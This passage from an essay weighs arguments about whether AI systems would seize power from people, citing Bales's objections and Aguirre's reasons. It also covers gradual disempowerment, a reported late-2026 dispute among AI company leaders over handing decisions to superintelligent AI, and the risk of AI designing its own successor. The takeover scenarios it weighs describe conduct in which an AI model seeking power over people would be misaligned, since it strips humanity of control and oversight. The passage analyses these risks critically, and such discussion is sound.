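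Bales argues that predictions of the worst outcomes depend on strong claims. AI would gain by ruling people only if it were strong enough to overpower them but still weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to serve it better than trade, although war often harms even the winner. And some systems would need goals that covered vast scales and long periods, because a system that aims only to give advice on one share trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling a civilisation.

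These are good objections to Aguirre's first reason, which depends on a conflict between people and AI. They are weaker against his second, because a loyal AGI could take over the fern's decisions without seeking power over the fern. Bales also deals only with AI that actively seizes power, so his doubts mostly don't apply to gradual disempowerment. He mentions that AI could make the world too complex for people to shape, and considers this worth thinking about, but sets it aside.

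Bales accepts that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if the strong claims are true. But he thinks the existing arguments for those claims are speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control on purpose. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, which competes with both companies. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to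 undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable and answers much of the charge. Someone can support letting a driverless car make life-critical decisions every minute and still want voters to decide which cars may use the roads. In Bales's terms, the passenger has given up a task without reducing humanity's say over civilisation. The opinions of some employees are also not the policy of their company or its chief executive.

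The employees' reported view is not absurd either. Bales leaves open whether some losses of human control might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing power to AI would be very different from a democracy losing it. But if people came to regret delegating control to a superintelligence that failed Aguirre's five requirements, they could not reverse the decision.

The distinction between tasks and government is hardest to apply to AI research. A company can assign the design of its next model to its current one, as it might assign any other engineering task. Yet the result could affect everybody, including people who never agreed to the assignment. In proposing a waiting period for much stronger models, Amodei treats this task as one that the law should restrict.
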